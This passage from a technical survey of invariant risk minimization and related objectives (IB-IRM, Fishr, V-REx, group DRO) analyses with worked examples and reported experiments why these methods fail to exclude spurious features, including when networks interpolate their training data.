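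The colour bit is not invariant, because its best weight is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Each time the second environment adjusts its contribution to raise the average to 0.8, the first adjusts its own to bring the average back to 0.6, so the two contributions drift apart without limit. If the game bounds the weights, an equilibrium exists for linear classifiers, but the theory guarantees its invariance only when no weight has reached its bound.

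According to *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), the game removes IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers, which brings it closer to the original two-level problem. Training is simple because it alternates gradient descent steps between the environments, but it is not guaranteed to converge. On a version of the task with coloured pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average relied on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule works because they know that high accuracy signals reliance on colour, which a user with real data might not know.

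On the coloured digits, the game with a fixed representation reached 59.9% test accuracy and the game with a learned one reached 49.1%. IRMv1 averaged 62.8% in the same paper's runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points compared with 2.7 for the fixed-representation game. That game was therefore more consistent than IRMv1 on this task, but not more accurate on average.

### The information bottleneck

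Another variant addresses tasks in which the invariant features alone predict the label as well as the whole input does. In the four-point task of the previous section, every linear classifier that weights the invariant feature more heavily than the spurious one makes no errors in any training environment. If the risk is the error rate, all these classifiers are invariant predictors, so the constraint rules out none of them, even with more environments of the same kind.

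Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add a preference for compression, based on the information bottleneck principle that a representation should retain as little as possible about the input beyond what is needed to predict the label. Among the accurate invariant predictors, their method selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information the output carries. In the four-point task with 90% agreement between the features, an output that keeps both features has an entropy of 1.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that keeps only the invariant feature.

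Compression alone would fail in other cases. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two invariant bits, with some noise, and a single spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The spurious bit is then a more accurate and more compact predictor than the two invariant bits. Only the invariance constraint excludes it, so the method uses both conditions.

Entropy is hard to optimise directly. For a given variance, a Gaussian variable has the highest entropy, so a low variance guarantees a low entropy. The practical objective, IB-IRM, therefore adds the variance of the output to IRMv1:

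$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big).$$

Variance is an imperfect stand-in, since a network can reduce it by shrinking all its outputs without dropping any feature.

For linear classification with fully informative invariant features, the exact version of IB-IRM provably reaches the lowest possible error in every environment, even if the spurious features take entirely new values, whereas ordinary training and IRM fail. This result requires that the invariant features stay within their training support and that, in training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise. For linear regression, IB-IRM keeps IRM's guarantee. In one linear test problem with three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42%, IRMv1 45% and IB-IRM 0%. In another, all three had errors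 close to 50%.

The variance term also speeds up the slow correction described in the previous section. In the four-point task with 90% agreement, using the variance term without the invariance penalty brings the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight below 0.001 by a time when the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

### Matching the variance of gradients

IRMv1 uses the average gradient with respect to one dummy number. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, use the gradients of the network's actual weights, and compare how much these vary from one example to the next. Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of environment $e$, and $g_e$ the average over its $n_e$ examples. The variance, computed separately for each weight, is

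$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e - 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} (g_e^i - g_e)^2.$$

Fishr adds to the average risk a penalty on the differences between these vectors, where $v$ is their mean over environments:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|} \sum_{e} \| v_e - v \|^2.$$

The rationale is that the loss must have similar curvature around the final weights in each environment if the network is to use one strategy for all of them. Suppose that a small change to one weight raises the risk by 0.01 in environment A and by 1 in environment B. Environment A then hardly determines that weight, and the network may have combined separate strategies for the two environments instead of finding a shared one. Curvature takes a lot of computation for a large network, but the variance of the gradients approximates it for each weight separately.

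Gradients grow with the loss, so matching their variance across environments, as Fishr does, tends to equalise the risks. Ramé and colleagues show that, for the final layer's bias term, the penalty compares the environments' mean squared errors, so this part is a form of V-REx. Fishr compares curvature as well as risks, and it uses differences between individual examples that earlier gradient-matching methods lost by averaging. It often applies the penalty only to the final layer to save memory and time.

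The argument about curvature assumes that training has reached a minimum in every environment at once and that the curvature of each weight can be treated separately. It also supports a looser notion of invariance than IRM's, because two environments can have equal risks and equal curvature even when the expected label for given features differs between them. Since Fishr brings the risks closer together, it probably has trouble, as V-REx does, with environments that differ in noise.

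## How the objective fails even with unlimited data

In the best case, IRM has unlimited data from every training environment and an optimiser that always finds the lowest value of the objective. Any failure under these conditions comes from the objective itself. Small samples and imperfect optimisation cause separate problems.

### Errors that cancel

With squared error, a predictor $\varphi$ satisfies the IRMv1 condition if $\mathbb{E}[(\varphi(X) - Y)\,\varphi(X)] = 0$ in each environment, so errors at different outputs can cancel. Kamath and colleagues found a version of the two-bit task where they do cancel and the resulting rule is worse than the one ordinary training learns.

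Shape noise is 0.1 in every environment, and colour noise is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments, so shape is the more reliable signal in both. At test, colour noise is 0.9. Each rule in this table changes sign when both bits do, so two numbers describe it: its prediction $a$ when both bits are $+1$, and its prediction $b$ when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. The loss is half the squared error.

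| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Loss in training 1 | Loss in training 2 | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, relaxed constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relaxed constraint is the gradient condition that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. In an environment with colour noise $\beta$, it becomes

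$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$. If the equation holds at two values of $\beta$, the terms with $\beta$ and the terms without it must therefore match separately:

$$(b - a)\big(0.8(a + b) - 1\big) = 0, \qquad 0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 = 0.9a - 0.1b.$$

The first equation holds if $a = b$, which means ignoring colour, or if $a + b = 1.25$. In the first case, the second equation leaves only the predictions 0 and 0.8, which are the two truly invariant rules. In the second case, it gives two more rules, $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(0.29, 0.96)$, both of which depend on colour.

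The rule $(0.96, 0.29)$ is wrong in both training environments. When the bits agree, it predicts 0.96, which is too high, since the best prediction is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it predicts 0.29, which is too low, since the best predictions are 0.38 and 0.50. The condition weights each error by how often the case occurs and by the size of the prediction, and the weighted errors cancel exactly in each environment. Of the four rules that satisfy the condition, this one has the lowest training loss, so the relaxed version of IRM selects it.

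More environments of the same kind do not help, because a rule that satisfies the condition at two levels of colour noise satisfies it at every level. The objective selects the shape-only rule only if the average colour noise in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not help either, because the solution moves smoothly from the ordinary rule to the relaxed one and depends increasingly on colour.

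The failure affects confidence but not accuracy, because all three trained rules take their sign from shape and so pick the wrong class 10% of the time at test. The two extra rules also exist only when the shape bit is fairly reliable. Repeating the algebra with shape noise $\alpha$ gives the condition $8\alpha(1 - \alpha) \leq 1$, which for noise below one half means $\alpha$ up to about 0.146. The original coloured-digit task has $\alpha = 0.25$, and there the relaxed and original constraints lead to the same rule. Kamath and colleagues report a similar failure with the logistic loss at a shape noise of 0.05.

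### Too few environments

Restoring the original constraint removes the cancelling errors, but a rule that satisfies it in every training environment may still fail elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues show how many environments it takes to prevent this in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$, and $d_e$ other features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Both $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ differ between environments, while the distribution of the invariant features given the label stays the same. The input is a linear mixture of all the features.

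Let $E$ be the number of training environments. If $E > d_e$, then except in degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a non-zero classifier uses none of the environment-dependent features. If $E \leq d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses those features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant rule, so IRM selects it over that rule.

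The construction looks for a direction $p$ such that

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment,}$$

for some constant $\tilde\mu$. The best weight for a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its mean for $y = +1$ divided by its variance. For the feature $p \cdot z_e$, with $p$ of length 1, the weight is $2\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu/\sigma_e^2 = 2\tilde\mu$. The variance cancels, so the same classifier is optimal in every training environment even though the feature's distribution changes.

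Suppose, for example, that two environment-dependent features each have variance 1, with means $(3, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 3)$ in the other. Their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 4 in both. Suppose also that one invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1. The invariant feature alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time. Adding the sum raises this to 99.9% in both training environments. In a new environment with means $(-3, -1)$, the combined rule is wrong 99% of the time.

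A third training environment with means $(1, 1)$ would expose the problem, because the best weight for the sum there is 2. No other combination of the two features would work either, since the three means do not lie on a line. In general, if the variances are equal, the construction works only if some hyperplane contains all the training means but not the origin. Linearly independent means always lie on such a hyperplane, but there can be at most $d_e$ of them, and one further mean will almost always lie off it.

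Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives conditions under which a rule based only on environment-dependent features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant rule. In the example, a rule using only the sum is right 99.8% of the time.

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, described in the previous section, requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation. For $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that is more than 100. If 10 of the 100 features are invariant, the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 91. If the same 100 features generate 10,000 measured inputs, such as pixels, the theorem requires more than 10,990 environments, while the condition still requires 91. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that their number is necessary, whereas the earlier theorem does not establish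 what happens with fewer environments. Even 91 is far more than the ten training locations in the camera-trap experiment.

The two-bit task needs only two environments because its inputs take only four values. Kamath and colleagues prove a general version for finitely many input values. If a parameter indexes the environments and every probability is an analytic function of that parameter (one whose values on any small region determine it everywhere), then almost any two training environments are enough to identify all the truly invariant predictors. This is because the inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a grouping that is not invariant in general will look invariant only for exceptional pairs of environments. Continuous features have infinitely many possible directions, so one can tune $p$ to the training environments. If the probabilities are continuous in the parameter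 but not analytic, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation can change outside the range they cover.

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) provide an experimental check in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, a set of six small problems, three of which are randomly rotated copies of the other three. By default, each has five invariant and five spurious features and three environments of 10,000 examples. At test time, they shuffle the spurious features between examples, so only a rule that ignores them reaches the lowest error. On a problem that closely follows the Gaussian model, ordinary training and IRMv1 both had errors of 47% to 49% with three environments, barely better than chance. IRMv1 approached the lowest possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features, as the theorem predicts. But the results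 varied a good deal between runs. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the test with six environments, the average error was 14% for IRMv1 and 33% for ordinary training, each with a standard deviation of 18 points.

### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to find a nonlinear counterpart to the linear argument, in which each environment removes one degree of freedom. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests there is none, because a nonlinear representation can behave differently on the training data than on all other data.

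The construction relies on the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. With 100 environment-dependent features of variance 1, almost every example lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ from the mean for its class and environment. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon d_e}$ around each of these means. For $\varepsilon = 2$ the radius is 14.1, and the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

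$$p_\varepsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\varepsilon - 1, (\varepsilon - 1)^2)/8\big) = e^{-12.5},$$

or about 3.7 in a million.

The representation always outputs the invariant features, but it outputs the environment-dependent features only outside the balls and sets them to zero inside. The classifier on top is the one that ordinary training would learn, with weights on both kinds of feature. Inside the balls, its weights on the environment-dependent features multiply zeros, so the predictor matches the invariant rule there, while everywhere else it matches the predictor that ordinary training would produce.

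The penalty is almost the same for this predictor as for the invariant one, because only examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient. The gradient is therefore of order $p_\varepsilon$, and its square is of order $p_\varepsilon^2$, about $10^{-11}$, times a factor that depends on the number of features and the size of their means. The predictor often has a lower risk than the invariant one outside the balls, because it uses more information there. That gain is proportional to $p_\varepsilon$ rather than $p_\varepsilon^2$, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the penalised objective can favour this predictor when there are many features.

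In a new environment whose means lie at a distance of 20 from every training mean, examples will typically lie $\sqrt{20^2 + 100} \approx 22$ from the training means. This is well outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like the ordinary classifier on nearly all of them. If the environment-dependent features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor's error exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. This error bound assumes that the ordinary classifier's weights on these features work reasonably well in every training environment.

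The original constraint would exclude this predictor, since its penalty is small but not zero. This is little help in practice, because a learner would need at least about 270,000 examples to expect even one outside the balls, and the number grows exponentially with $d_e$. If the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, the construction would do no harm. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ordinary or worst-case training should then do just as well as IRM. They extend all these results to later objectives such as V-REx.

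### Representations that reveal the environment

Kamath and colleagues point out that this construction needs training environments that barely overlap. If the environments don't overlap at all, the original constraint can fail too, because it doesn't restrict feature values that occur in only one environment.

Suppose two hospitals print their names on their X-ray images, and 90% of the patients at one and 10% at the other have the disease. A representation that outputs only the hospital's name satisfies the constraint, and a classifier that uses it is right 90% of the time at these hospitals but useless at a third. Every representation that includes the name satisfies the constraint, even one that keeps the whole image. IRM therefore reduces to ordinary training whenever the input reveals which environment it came from.

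In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how far networks exploit this. They argue that IRMv1 succeeds on the original coloured digits partly because the two training environments look so similar that it is hard to tell which one an image came from. Their variant has three colours, and the share of labels that are 1 is 90% in the first training environment and 10% in the second. A share $\rho$ of the images with label 1 is green in the first environment and blue in the second, and the same share of the images with label 0 is red in both. A network can therefore guess the environment from the colour and then the label from the environment. At $\rho = 0.9$, this is right 88% of the time in training, compared with 75% for predicting the label from shape.

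To fix this, Guo and colleagues add a second penalty, which pushes the features of images with the same label to have the same distribution in every environment. Features that reveal the environment violate this condition. In one version, they train a second network to predict the environment from the features and the label, and train the main network to make those predictions fail. They chose the final models without using test data, and the table gives test accuracy.

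| $\rho$ | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with matching | Matching alone | Ordinary training on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.2% | 58.0% | 70.2% | 30.4% | 73.1% |
| 0.85 | 27.8% | 50.6% | 63.9% | 29.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.90 | 24.6% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 25.5% | 73.6% |

The combination clearly helps at the two lower values of $\rho$, but the benefit disappears at 0.9. Balancing the two labels within each environment did not help IRMv1 either. Balancing makes the environment alone uninformative about the label, but a representation can still combine the environment with the colour.

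These experiments do not isolate the effect of non-overlapping features, because colour does not perfectly predict the environment. At $\rho = 0.9$, 5% of the images in the second environment are green. In the first environment 99% of green images have label 1, compared with 10% in the second, so a rule based on the guessed environment violates the original constraint. The low accuracy of IRMv1 must therefore also have another cause, such as a penalty too weak to outweigh the gain in training accuracy. IRMv1 was still about 25 points better than ordinary training at every $\rho$.

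### When the invariant features determine the label

In all these failures, the spurious features add information about the label that the invariant features lack. Photographs labelled by people are usually different, because the animal's shape determines the label and the background adds no further information. IRM's constraint becomes ineffective in this case. When the risk is the error rate, the constraint allows many error-free rules that use the spurious feature, as in the four-point task.

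Whether this matters depends on the values the spurious features take at test. Suppose that an invariant feature and a spurious one are each $+1$ or $-1$ in training, and that a rule gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. The rule is always right in training, even when the features disagree. But if the spurious feature is $-3$ at test while the invariant one is $+1$, the score is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the prediction is wrong. As an earlier section explained, no method has a guarantee unless the invariant features stay within their training support. Theorem 3 of Ahuja and colleagues shows that, in linear classification, both ordinary training and IRM fail even under this condition when the spurious features leave their own training support.

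The information bottleneck, which prefers outputs with low entropy, repairs this. In the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, the spurious features in training are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise, $z_{spu} = A z_{inv} + W$. The score of any linear rule is then

$$w_{inv} \cdot z_{inv} + w_{spu} \cdot z_{spu} = (w_{inv} + A^\top w_{spu}) \cdot z_{inv} + w_{spu} \cdot W.$$

Dropping the last term gives a rule that uses only invariant features. This rule still classifies all the training data correctly, because the noise has mean zero and the original score was on the correct side of the boundary for every value of the noise. If the noise is independent of the invariant features, dropping the term also lowers the entropy, so a rule with the lowest entropy cannot use the spurious features.

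Some tasks need both compression and invariance. Suppose the label is a noisy copy of an invariant bit, and there are two spurious bits, one a noisy copy of the invariant bit and the other a noisy copy of the label. The invariance constraint excludes representations that use the copy of the label, because the reliability of that copy varies between environments. But it allows representations that use the copy of the invariant bit, so compression is needed to exclude them.

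The experimental support is mixed. One test problem from Aubin and colleagues imitates classifying cows and camels. The background agrees with the animal in 95% to 99% of the examples. The invariant features determine the label but are scaled down by a factor of 100, so a rule that relies on them needs large weights. Ordinary training and IRMv1 both had errors of 40% to 50%, although an error of zero is possible. IB-IRM, which combines compression with the IRMv1 penalty, solved the problem with three environments, as the previous section reported. With six environments, its average error was 43%, while compression without the invariance penalty had an error of 2%. Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when it is unknown whether the invariant features determine the label, because it is the only method with a guarantee in both cases. The guarantee did not hold for the practical version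 in the six-environment runs. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning of the penalty weights would help where the combination does worse.

### Coding-rate reduction

A result from September 2026 shows that the problem is not specific to objectives based on prediction risk. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, analyse an objective that shapes the geometry of the representation. It gives every input a feature vector of length 1, spreads the vectors of the whole dataset over as many directions as possible, and compresses those of each class into few. With $M$ the average of $zz^\top$ over all feature vectors $z$, $M_y$ the same average within class $y$, $p_y$ the frequency of that class, and $k$ a constant set by the coding precision, the objective to maximise is

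$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + kM) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p_y \log\det(I + kM_y).$$

In their model, one bit always equals the label, and another differs from the label with a probability $\delta_e$ that depends on the environment. A representation that uses only the stable bit maximises the objective, while one that uses only the unstable bit falls short by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + \tfrac{k^2}{1+k}\delta_e(1 - \delta_e)\big)$. With $k = 4$ and $\delta_e = 0.001$ in training, the objective is 0.294 for the stable bit and 0.292 for the unstable bit. If the unstable bit is wrong 99.9% of the time at test, so is the classifier built on it, even though every combination of the two bits occurs in training.

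Zhou and colleagues then require a single coding operator, the counterpart of IRM's shared classifier, to be optimal in every training environment. The representation based on the unstable bit satisfies this invariance requirement exactly.

The stable representation still has the higher value whenever $\delta_e$ is positive, so perfect optimisation would select it in this model. The two tie only if the unstable bit is also perfectly predictive in training, and then no training data could distinguish them. The theorem therefore shows that a nearly optimal value is no evidence of stability, not that the optimum is wrong. A ResNet trained on Waterbirds with the coding objective, but without the invariance requirement, correctly classified 46.8% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds and only 10.9% of the waterbirds on land.

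### Conditions under which IRM is optimal

The most general positive result is that of Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contain every distribution in which the label has a given relation to $X_1$. Neither linearity nor a particular causal model is necessary. For squared error, they prove that every solution of the original two-level IRM problem minimises the worst-case risk under four conditions:

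- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training data cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The label has a continuous probability density given $X_1$.

The proof has two parts. First, predicting the expected label given $X_1$ minimises the worst-case risk, because some environment makes $X_2$ uninformative and no rule can do better there. Second, every representation that is invariant across all environments depends on $X_1$ alone. If its output changed with $X_2$ for some fixed $X_1$, one could build two environments in which $X_2$ tracks the label in opposite ways, and the same output would correspond to different expected labels in the two environments. IRM must therefore choose among functions of $X_1$, and the one with the lowest training risk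 is the expected label given $X_1$.

In most of the failures above, one of these assumptions does not hold. The first condition fails when there are too few environments or when the inputs reveal the environment, because some representations are then invariant in training but not in general. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has found sufficient conditions for the first condition to hold in their general setting. For classification with cross-entropy, they replace the fourth condition with a requirement that at least two labels be possible for every value of $X_1$, which excludes the case where the invariant features determine the label. They also assume that the learner solves the two-level problem exactly, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1.

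Another counterexample, from Kamath and colleagues, shows why the wide range of environments matters. They construct a family with two features, each of which is an invariant predictor by itself, but no invariant predictor uses both. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature because its loss is lower there, but that loss approaches 0.5 in other environments. Toyota and Fukumizu object that this family was built to produce the failure. Their own setting avoids the failure because $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is so large that only functions of $X_1$ can be invariant, but a real set of environments may well be narrower.

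### What training finds

Most of the negative results concern the minimum of an objective, or the existence of a bad predictor close to it. Gradient descent on a network may reach a different predictor. For instance, the theorem about balls does not show that any network learns to recognise the regions around its training means, and Rosenfeld and colleagues do not claim that it does.

To test their analysis on trained networks, Kamath and colleagues coloured MNIST digits with the noise levels of their counterexample and trained small fully connected networks 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, although in theory IRMv1's should have been higher. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processes the digit and the overall colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model. On the original coloured digits, IRMv1 had a clearly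 lower test loss than ordinary training, as in the first experiments. However, the run with the best value of the training objective, which a user without test data would probably have chosen, did notably worse at test than a rule that always outputs zero.

Training can also succeed without a theoretical guarantee. In the regression problem of Aubin and colleagues, where the label has five causes and five effects, IRMv1 came close to the lowest possible error with only three environments. The guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than seven environments for a representation that keeps the five causes. Adding spurious features did not hurt IRMv1 on this problem, although it did on the Gaussian one.

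## Why networks that fit their training data perfectly escape the constraint

The failures in the previous section can occur even with unlimited data. On a finite dataset, a large network can escape the constraint more simply by fitting every training example, which makes it an interpolating model. Its training loss is close to zero in every environment, so any penalty that compares losses or their gradients between environments is also close to zero, whatever features the network uses on new data.

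### How the penalties vanish

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let $f(x)$ be the network's output. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive if the prediction is right. To the derivative that IRMv1 penalises, each example contributes

$$\frac{d}{dw} \log(1 + e^{-wm})\Big|_{w=1} = -\frac{m}{1 + e^m}.$$

The intended solution makes these contributions cancel. In the coloured-digit task, the best shape-only rule outputs about 1.10 or −1.10, because shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Each correct prediction contributes −0.27 and each wrong one +0.82. Correct predictions are three times as common, so the total is zero.

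A network that has memorised the mislabelled examples makes no errors in training, so nothing cancels. It can instead shrink every contribution by increasing the margins. This table gives the values when every example has the same margin:

| Margin $m$ | Loss | Size of the gradient | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
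| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ |

At a margin of 10, the penalty is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Doubling all the outputs divides it by more than 100 million, so a network can escape the constraint at any fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ by scaling up its outputs. With squared error, a network that fits every label exactly has a penalty of zero.

The variance of the risks, which V-REx penalises, vanishes in the same way. If every margin is at least 10, every environment's risk lies between 0 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the variance is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

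Penalties can be small on the training examples but large on new ones. Suppose that a network memorises the training images whose colour disagrees with the label and classifies all other images by colour, with margins of magnitude 10. Both penalties are then negligible in training, but the network classifies only about 10% of test images correctly. It would also confidently misclassify 20% of new images from the first training environment and 10% from the second, giving IRMv1 penalties of about 4 and 1. Computing the penalty on examples that the network had not already fitted could therefore reveal its reliance on colour.

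Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, work out which classifier IRMv1 selects when a linear classifier can separate the training data. They add a small penalty on the size of the weights and let it shrink to zero. For the logistic loss, any direction that the weights then approach is the direction of the max-margin classifier on the pooled data. This is because both the loss and the IRMv1 penalty fall exponentially as the smallest margin grows, so for large weights the objective is lowest in the direction that maximises this margin. Ordinary training approaches the same classifier, so the environment labels no longer have any effect. The max-margin classifier often uses spurious features, as an earlier section explained.

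### Worst-group training and regularisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest loss over known groups, has the same weakness. If the loss is zero on every training example, both the average loss and the highest group loss are as low as possible.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem on three datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built the first, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and the smallest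 group is sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentences. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group:

| Training | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
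| Strong penalty on the weights | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, and group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. On the third, Waterbirds, it gained 17 points, which shows that two objectives with the same minimum can still lead to different networks.

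The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, which kept the networks from fitting all the training data. The choice of objective then made a large difference. Ordinary training fit the rare groups poorly, with only 35.7% training accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the data, had a similar effect and was the only one of the two methods that worked for BERT.

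The gains came with lower average accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 93.2% for early-stopped group DRO and 97.3% for ordinary training with standard settings. Regularisation also left some overfitting in the small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower at test than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a tunable constant, so that small groups count for more in the maximum over groups.

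### Larger models and memorisation

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), varied model size directly. They weighted every example by the inverse of its group's frequency, so that all groups counted equally in the loss. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As they widened the network, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, compared with 42.4% for the best model with no training error. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

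Their explanation, which Qiao and Low later applied to label noise, is that interpolating models favour the features that leave the fewest examples to memorise. We can count these examples for one of their simulations, which has 3,000 training examples and a spurious attribute that matches the label in 90% of them. There are 100 invariant features with a noise variance of 100 and 100 spurious features with a noise variance of 1. The best rule that uses only the invariant features is wrong about 16% of the time, so a model based on it has to memorise about 480 examples. A model based on the spurious features has to memorise only the 300 examples in which the attribute and the label disagree. In the simulation, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

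Discarding majority examples changes these counts, whereas giving minority examples more weight does not. If 300 majority and 300 minority examples remain, a model that uses the spurious rule still has to memorise 300 examples, while one that uses the invariant rule has to memorise only about 95. Sagawa and colleagues found that such subsampling works much better than weighting for large models. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

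In these simulations, a large model had the lowest worst-group error when uninformative noise replaced the spurious features or when the groups were equal in size, so model size alone did not raise worst-group error.

### When every interpolating rule fails

These results concern particular training methods, and a cleverer method might interpolate and still be invariant. Wald and colleagues prove that in some settings no method can do both. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

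$$x = y\mu_c + \theta\, y\mu_s + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The invariant ("core") direction $\mu_c$ has length $r_c$, and the perpendicular spurious direction $\mu_s$ has length $r_s$. A number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 determines the environment. The training set has $N = N_1 + N_2$ examples, $N_1$ from an environment with $\theta = 1$ and $N_2$ from one with $\theta = \theta_2$, and each example is marked with its environment. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all values of $\theta$.

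A linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ has the error

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mu_c + \theta\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mu_s}{\sigma \|\mathbf{w}\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. If the classifier's overlap with the spurious direction, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mu_s$, is at least as large as its overlap with the core direction, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mu_c$, the fraction is zero or negative at $\theta = -1$. The robust error is then at least one half.

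The theorem requires an interpolating classifier to separate the data with some positive margin $\gamma$, meaning that $y\,\mathbf{w} \cdot x / \|\mathbf{w}\| > \gamma \sigma \sqrt{d}$ for every training example. It takes any sample sizes above 65, any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$ and any target error $\varepsilon$. There are then values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d$ for which the following claims all hold, each with probability at least 99%:

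- **Invariance is attainable.** An algorithm that does not interpolate has a robust error below $\varepsilon$.
- **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of $yx$ over all the training examples is a classifier that separates them with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
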